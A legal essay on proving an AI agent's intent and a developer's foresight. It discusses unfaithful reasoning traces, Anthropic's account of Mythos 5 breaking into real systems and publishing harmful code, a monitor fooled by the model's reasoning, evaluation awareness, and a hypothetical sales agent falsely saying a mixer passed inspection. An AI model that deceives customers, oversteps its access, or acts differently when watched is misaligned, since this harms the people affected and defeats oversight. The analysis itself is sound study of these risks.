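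Mukherjee and Chang's argument from training data goes too far. They argue that a developer that trains a system on material describing a risk cannot claim ignorance of that risk, though they accept that courts must still work out the limits. A large language model learns from much of the public internet, which describes nearly every known kind of fraud, so almost anything an agent did would be foreseeable. That would undermine their own safe harbour, which protects a developer from liability for behaviour that neither a reasonable developer nor the system's own predictions would have flagged.

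### Whether a reasoning trace gives the real reason

Many reasoning traces do not faithfully explain an agent's decisions, though the trace looks like the best evidence of the agent's aim. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls a trace faithful only if it identifies everything that mattered to the model's decision and correctly describes how those factors guided it. A jury may well take a trace that reads "it failed, but they won't buy it if I tell them" for a confession, whether or not the trace is faithful.

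Part of the reason is how developers train the models. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes training methods that reward a correct final answer without directly considering the reasoning that led to it. It argues that if correct answers often come with invalid reasoning, the reasoning trace is not straightforward evidence of how the model reached its answer.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests a model's explanations by changing the situation and checking whether its behaviour responds as the explanation implies. It found reasoning traces that omitted important parts of a decision without stating anything false. It also describes work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who found that leading models contradicted themselves, without using prompts designed to mislead them. A model might answer yes both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater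 than X, with a trace supporting each answer.

Most of the numbers on how often reasoning traces disclose what influenced a model come from experiments with planted hints. Researchers slip a clue to the answer into a question, check that the clue influences the model, and then see whether the trace mentions it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models disclosed relying on the hint less than 20% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to the model DeepSeek-R1. Its traces acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Disclosure by the same model can therefore vary widely with the kind of hint, and neither figure may apply to an agent selling mixers.

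*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs to write out its reasoning to do the task well. An agent that manages several fake identities over many hours, as AISI's did, probably needs its notes. A sales agent can answer "it passed" without writing out its reasoning, so its trace is weaker evidence. The paper also mentions "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer.

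A court should therefore be cautious about a trace that looks innocent. If most traces omit a hint that changed the answer, a dealer cannot clear its agent by showing that the trace contains no mention of deception. An explicit plan to mislead is better evidence, especially if the agent then carried it out step by step, because its actions corroborate the trace.

### How Anthropic changed its account of the break-ins

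Anthropic relied too heavily on traces when it first explained how its models had broken into real companies' systems. On 30 July 2026 it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their traces. By 31 August it was also blaming "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions. In its September assessment, it settled on two faults in the models, "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". Anthropic conceded that the model's statements had been too weak a basis for its confident claims about what the model believed.

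Anthropic changed its mind after running experiments on the records. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 had published harmful code in a public software library. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result Mythos 5 had received during the incident, one at a time and without the surrounding history. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly made that judgment for only 1% of its actions.

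Anthropic also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the code, with and without added evidence that the network was real. The evidence raised the share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about 45% of the time either way. When a message stated outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never published the code by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so.

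These results are good evidence that the model's doubts had little influence on what it did, but they do not show that it was lying about its beliefs. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading in its reasoning. Mythos 5 did admit possible harm more often when told that operators would not read its answer (27% of the time, against 13%), but Anthropic considers this a small effect.

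The trace also misled another AI system. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's written reasoning, and about 50% when it could not. Jurors who read many pages about a "simulated internet" might be persuaded just as easily.

A plaintiff cannot prove the mental element of a crime by quoting Anthropic's word "recklessness", which refers to a model's tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Legal recklessness requires a person who was aware of the risk, and Anthropic was not describing any of its staff. "Biased reasoning" resembles wilful blindness, but wilful blindness is also a finding about a person. Nobody cross-examined the engineers who chose these words, and Anthropic reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it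 means for a model to hold a belief.

Still, the September account deserves more weight than the July one. The July account put most of the blame on a badly configured test environment, so Anthropic had a reason to prefer it, but the company moved to an explanation that reflects worse on its product. Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, with access to records and staff.

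A lawyer suing over one of these break-ins would probably find a decision Anthropic made while training Mythos 5 more useful. The company trained two versions. The first practised on tasks designed to teach it appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. The second was trained without them. It did slightly worse on Anthropic's alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company is now reasonably confident that removing the tasks was a mistake.

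That decision could support a negligence claim, because Anthropic chose the more convenient version over a possibly safer one. The company could answer that the difference in test results was within the usual variation between training runs, and that it had weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy. Both points are fair, since negligence depends on what was reasonable at the time. But the parties would at least be arguing about a human decision, which courts know how to judge.

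### Reading a model's internal activity

If a model's written reasoning is unreliable, investigators can try to examine its internal activity. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) translates that activity into a paragraph of English. Anthropic used one on the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 explicitly referred to a simulation. In 44 of them, or 19%, the translation indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did.

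The company also applied the tool to 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 had called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. In 103 of them, about 4%, repeated readings suggested that the model was rationalising. One translation described it as "building a justification for continuing". That phrase may simply describe the text accurately, because the model was writing an argument for why it could continue.

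NLAs can also produce made-up readings, and Anthropic concludes only that the readings "weakly suggest" a mismatch between what the model wrote and its internal state. *Would this change your answer?* found that interpretability tools, which researchers use to study a model's internal workings, brought no improvement in a test on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, with its reasoning switched on.

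American federal judges must decide whether an expert's method is reliable before a jury hears the results, and they can consider how often the method is wrong. An expert who relied on NLA readings would have trouble giving an error rate. Even a perfect reading would show only that the model's internal activity represented the network as real. The bakery's lawyers would still need to show that the agent sent the false message in order to make the sale. For now, these tools are more useful for finding leads in an investigation than for proving what an agent was aiming at.

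### Whose knowledge counts when software acts alone

The leading case on what the humans knew is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed most of the exchange's orders, and the exchange began to run out of offers. Its software then automatically bought ether, a cryptocurrency, for two customers who had traded with borrowed funds. The best offers came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software had priced each ether at about 10 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

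Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the customers had made a fundamental mistake and B2C2 had known about it. But nobody at B2C2 had known about the trades when they happened, so the Singapore Court of Appeal examined the state of mind of Maxime Boonen, the director who had written nearly all of B2C2's software. The court asked whether he had set the price knowing, or when he should have known, that only someone who was mistaken would ever accept it, and whether he had meant to profit from that mistake. It found that he had not. Boonen had mainly wanted to keep the program running, and to protect B2C2, if the exchange ran out of other prices. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

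The trial judge had considered only what Boonen knew when he wrote the software. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* explains that the appeal court also considered what the programmer knew up to the moment of the contract. Programmers who learn about a mistake and leave the software running to exploit it therefore cannot rely on having been unaware of it when they wrote the software. Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" only on the morning after the trades.

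This test works because B2C2's software was deterministic: the same input always produced the same output. Somebody had typed in the price of 10 bitcoin, and the court could ask him why. The agent's statement that "the mixer passed" came instead from habits it learned in training, and it might answer the same question truthfully one time and falsely the next. The court also has no single programmer to question, because the developer trained the agent and the dealer's manager gave it its task. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines how the Singapore rules apply to systems like this when no human is involved in their decisions.

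Some of the reasoning does apply to trained models. The Singapore Court of Appeal expected programmers to foresee only the type of mistake, not the exact one. A developer could similarly know that its sales agents misstate inspection results without having heard of the bakery. The extended period would also cover a manager who learned about the lies in March and left the agent running until the bakery bought its mixer in April.

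One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened, and he thought any such trader would have recognised a fundamental error at once. In the mixer case, anyone at the dealer who saw the message next to the inspection record would have known that the message was false. This approach suits trained models better than the majority's because it doesn't require a court to reconstruct what somebody thought months earlier. But it attributes to people knowledge they did not have. That is acceptable if the dealer only has to take back the mixer and refund the price, but it would be a poor basis for finding fraud.

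### What the published evidence warns companies about

A company has a weaker claim that a lie was unforeseeable if someone has already published evidence of similar lies. Several kinds of evidence are now available, and different people would learn of different risks from each.

| Published evidence | What it warns of | Whom it affects most |
|---|---|---|
| Vending-machine simulations, including the study presented at New York University | Business agents make false claims to customers and rivals | Developers of sales agents, and operators who know about the results |
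| Anthropic's reports on its models | Reckless actions in pursuit of a user's goals | Anthropic, and businesses that use the models |
| AISI's incident report | Fake identities and pressure on real people | Anyone who later gives a similar agent open internet access |
| A dealer's own customer complaints | False statements about its own products | The dealer |

The law expects more of developers than of dealers. Mukherjee and Chang cite *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case in which a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert. By that standard, a company that builds sales agents should know about the simulations in which roughly one email in twelve contained a false claim, even if none of its staff had read the research. A bakery-equipment dealer doesn't have to follow computer science research, but it should read the warnings that come with the software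 it leases. Recklessness is harder to prove against either company, because it requires that someone was actually aware of the risk.

Developers can hardly deny knowing what they have published. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, which describes its tests of the model, states that the model sometimes takes "reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals". According to the card, analysis of the model's internal activity indicates that it is aware that these actions are transgressive. That statement is excellent proof of what Anthropic knew, though a court might not accept it as proof of what the model was aware of. An earlier Anthropic risk report warned that Mythos Preview could use "concerning actions to work around obstacles to task success".

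A warning also has to concern a similar kind of risk. American courts generally allow plaintiffs to use earlier accidents as evidence of notice if the accidents were similar enough. A model's attack on a computer during a hacking exercise is weak evidence of whether it will lie about a mixer, and Anthropic considers the behaviour in its incidents unlikely when nobody has told the model to conduct a cyberattack. A better warning for a sales business is Anthropic's report that Claude Fable 5 rationalised fixing prices in a simulated business, although the model had earlier called the practice unethical.

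Very general warnings are weaker evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes Anthropic's statement that reckless and deceptive behaviours "do not appear to be completely absent" from Mythos Preview. The same is probably true of every capable model on the market. If such a statement were enough to prove recklessness, nobody could sell or use any of them without legal risk.

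Test figures can also mislead. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of the recent incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into another company's system, in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 did so in 31%. But an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic does not know how often similar conditions arise in real use. A plaintiff could use these figures to show that Anthropic knew about the risk, but not to show how likely a particular customer was to be deceived.

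Anthropic also admits that its tests before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. That would help it argue that it could not have foreseen the first break-ins, but the same argument will be harder to make next time because the company now knows that a model can do well in those tests and still cause serious harm.

### Whether publishing increases a company's exposure

When a company publishes test results in a system card, it gives victims evidence they can read without first filing a lawsuit. The company's own statements are usually admissible against it.

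But keeping the results secret is not much safer. In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), which Mukherjee and Chang cite, the plaintiffs relied on Ford's internal cost analyses to show that the company knew about the dangers of the Pinto's fuel system. In *Toole v. Baxter* (2000), an appeals court allowed a manufacturer's internal study of breast implants as evidence of notice. American plaintiffs can demand such documents once a case is under way, and a jury is likely to think worse of a company that knew about a danger and told nobody.

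Sellers are most tempted to skip testing altogether where liability depends on recklessness or actual knowledge. Ignorance doesn't protect them in the same way under negligence law, which treats them as knowing what reasonable testing would have revealed.

Publication also shifts some of the risk to operators. If a dealer received a system card describing false statements to customers and then let the agent write to customers unchecked, it can no longer claim it had no reason for suspicion. The developer would argue that it gave fair warning, but that argument has limits, because under American product liability law a warning is not a substitute for a safer design that is reasonably available.

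The law already protects some safety work from being used in court. Under the federal rules of evidence, plaintiffs generally cannot use a company's later safety improvements to prove that it was negligent. Plaintiffs suing over the break-ins therefore probably could not use Anthropic's new monitors as proof of negligence. Many courts admit the investigation that led to an improvement, so they might admit the company's statement about the missing training exercises. Aviation law is more protective and bars the National Transportation Safety Board's reports on the causes of accidents from damages suits, although victims can prove the same facts by other means. AI companies have no comparable protection when they investigate their own incidents.

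### Evidence that could decide the mixer case

The best evidence of the agent's aim would come from running it again under different conditions. The message to the bakery doesn't show whether the agent lied to win a sale or wrote "passed" out of habit, because it would use the same word in both cases. A rerun could use buyers who want a broken mixer for spare parts. If the agent is aiming at sales, it would probably tell them that the machine failed, even when it passed.

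| What the record shows | What the buyer wants | Reply from an agent that says whatever sells | Reply from an agent that writes "passed" by habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | A working mixer | "Passed" | "Passed" |
| Failed | A mixer for spare parts | "Failed" | "Passed" |
| Passed | A working mixer | "Passed" | "Passed" |
| Passed | A mixer for spare parts | "Failed" | "Passed" |

An expert could run each version a hundred times. If the agent often told parts buyers that a working mixer had failed, the message to the bakery would be hard to explain as a habit or a random error. Those results would also help the baker's aunt, who needs more than one false answer to show that the agent is defective.

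The expert would need the same model version, instructions and records, which the developer and the dealer may not have kept. The agent might also behave better if it recognised the test. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 shows significant awareness of being evaluated and does not always mention it in its reasoning. Honest behaviour in the test would therefore not fully clear the agent. Even a convincing result would establish only the agent's aim, so the bakery's deceit claim would still need a court or legislature to attribute that aim to the dealer.

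Proving foresight requires less science. The bakery's lawyers would ask the developer for the results of its sales tests, the versions it compared before release and its reasons for choosing the one it released. They would ask the dealer for customer complaints, risk warnings and anything showing that the manager had read them. The dates matter as much as the contents, because a test result from the week after the sale shows that the danger existed but not that anyone knew about it before the sale. An email from the week before the sale, with the manager complaining that the agent "keeps telling people things passed", would help the bakery more than any reading of the model's internal activity.
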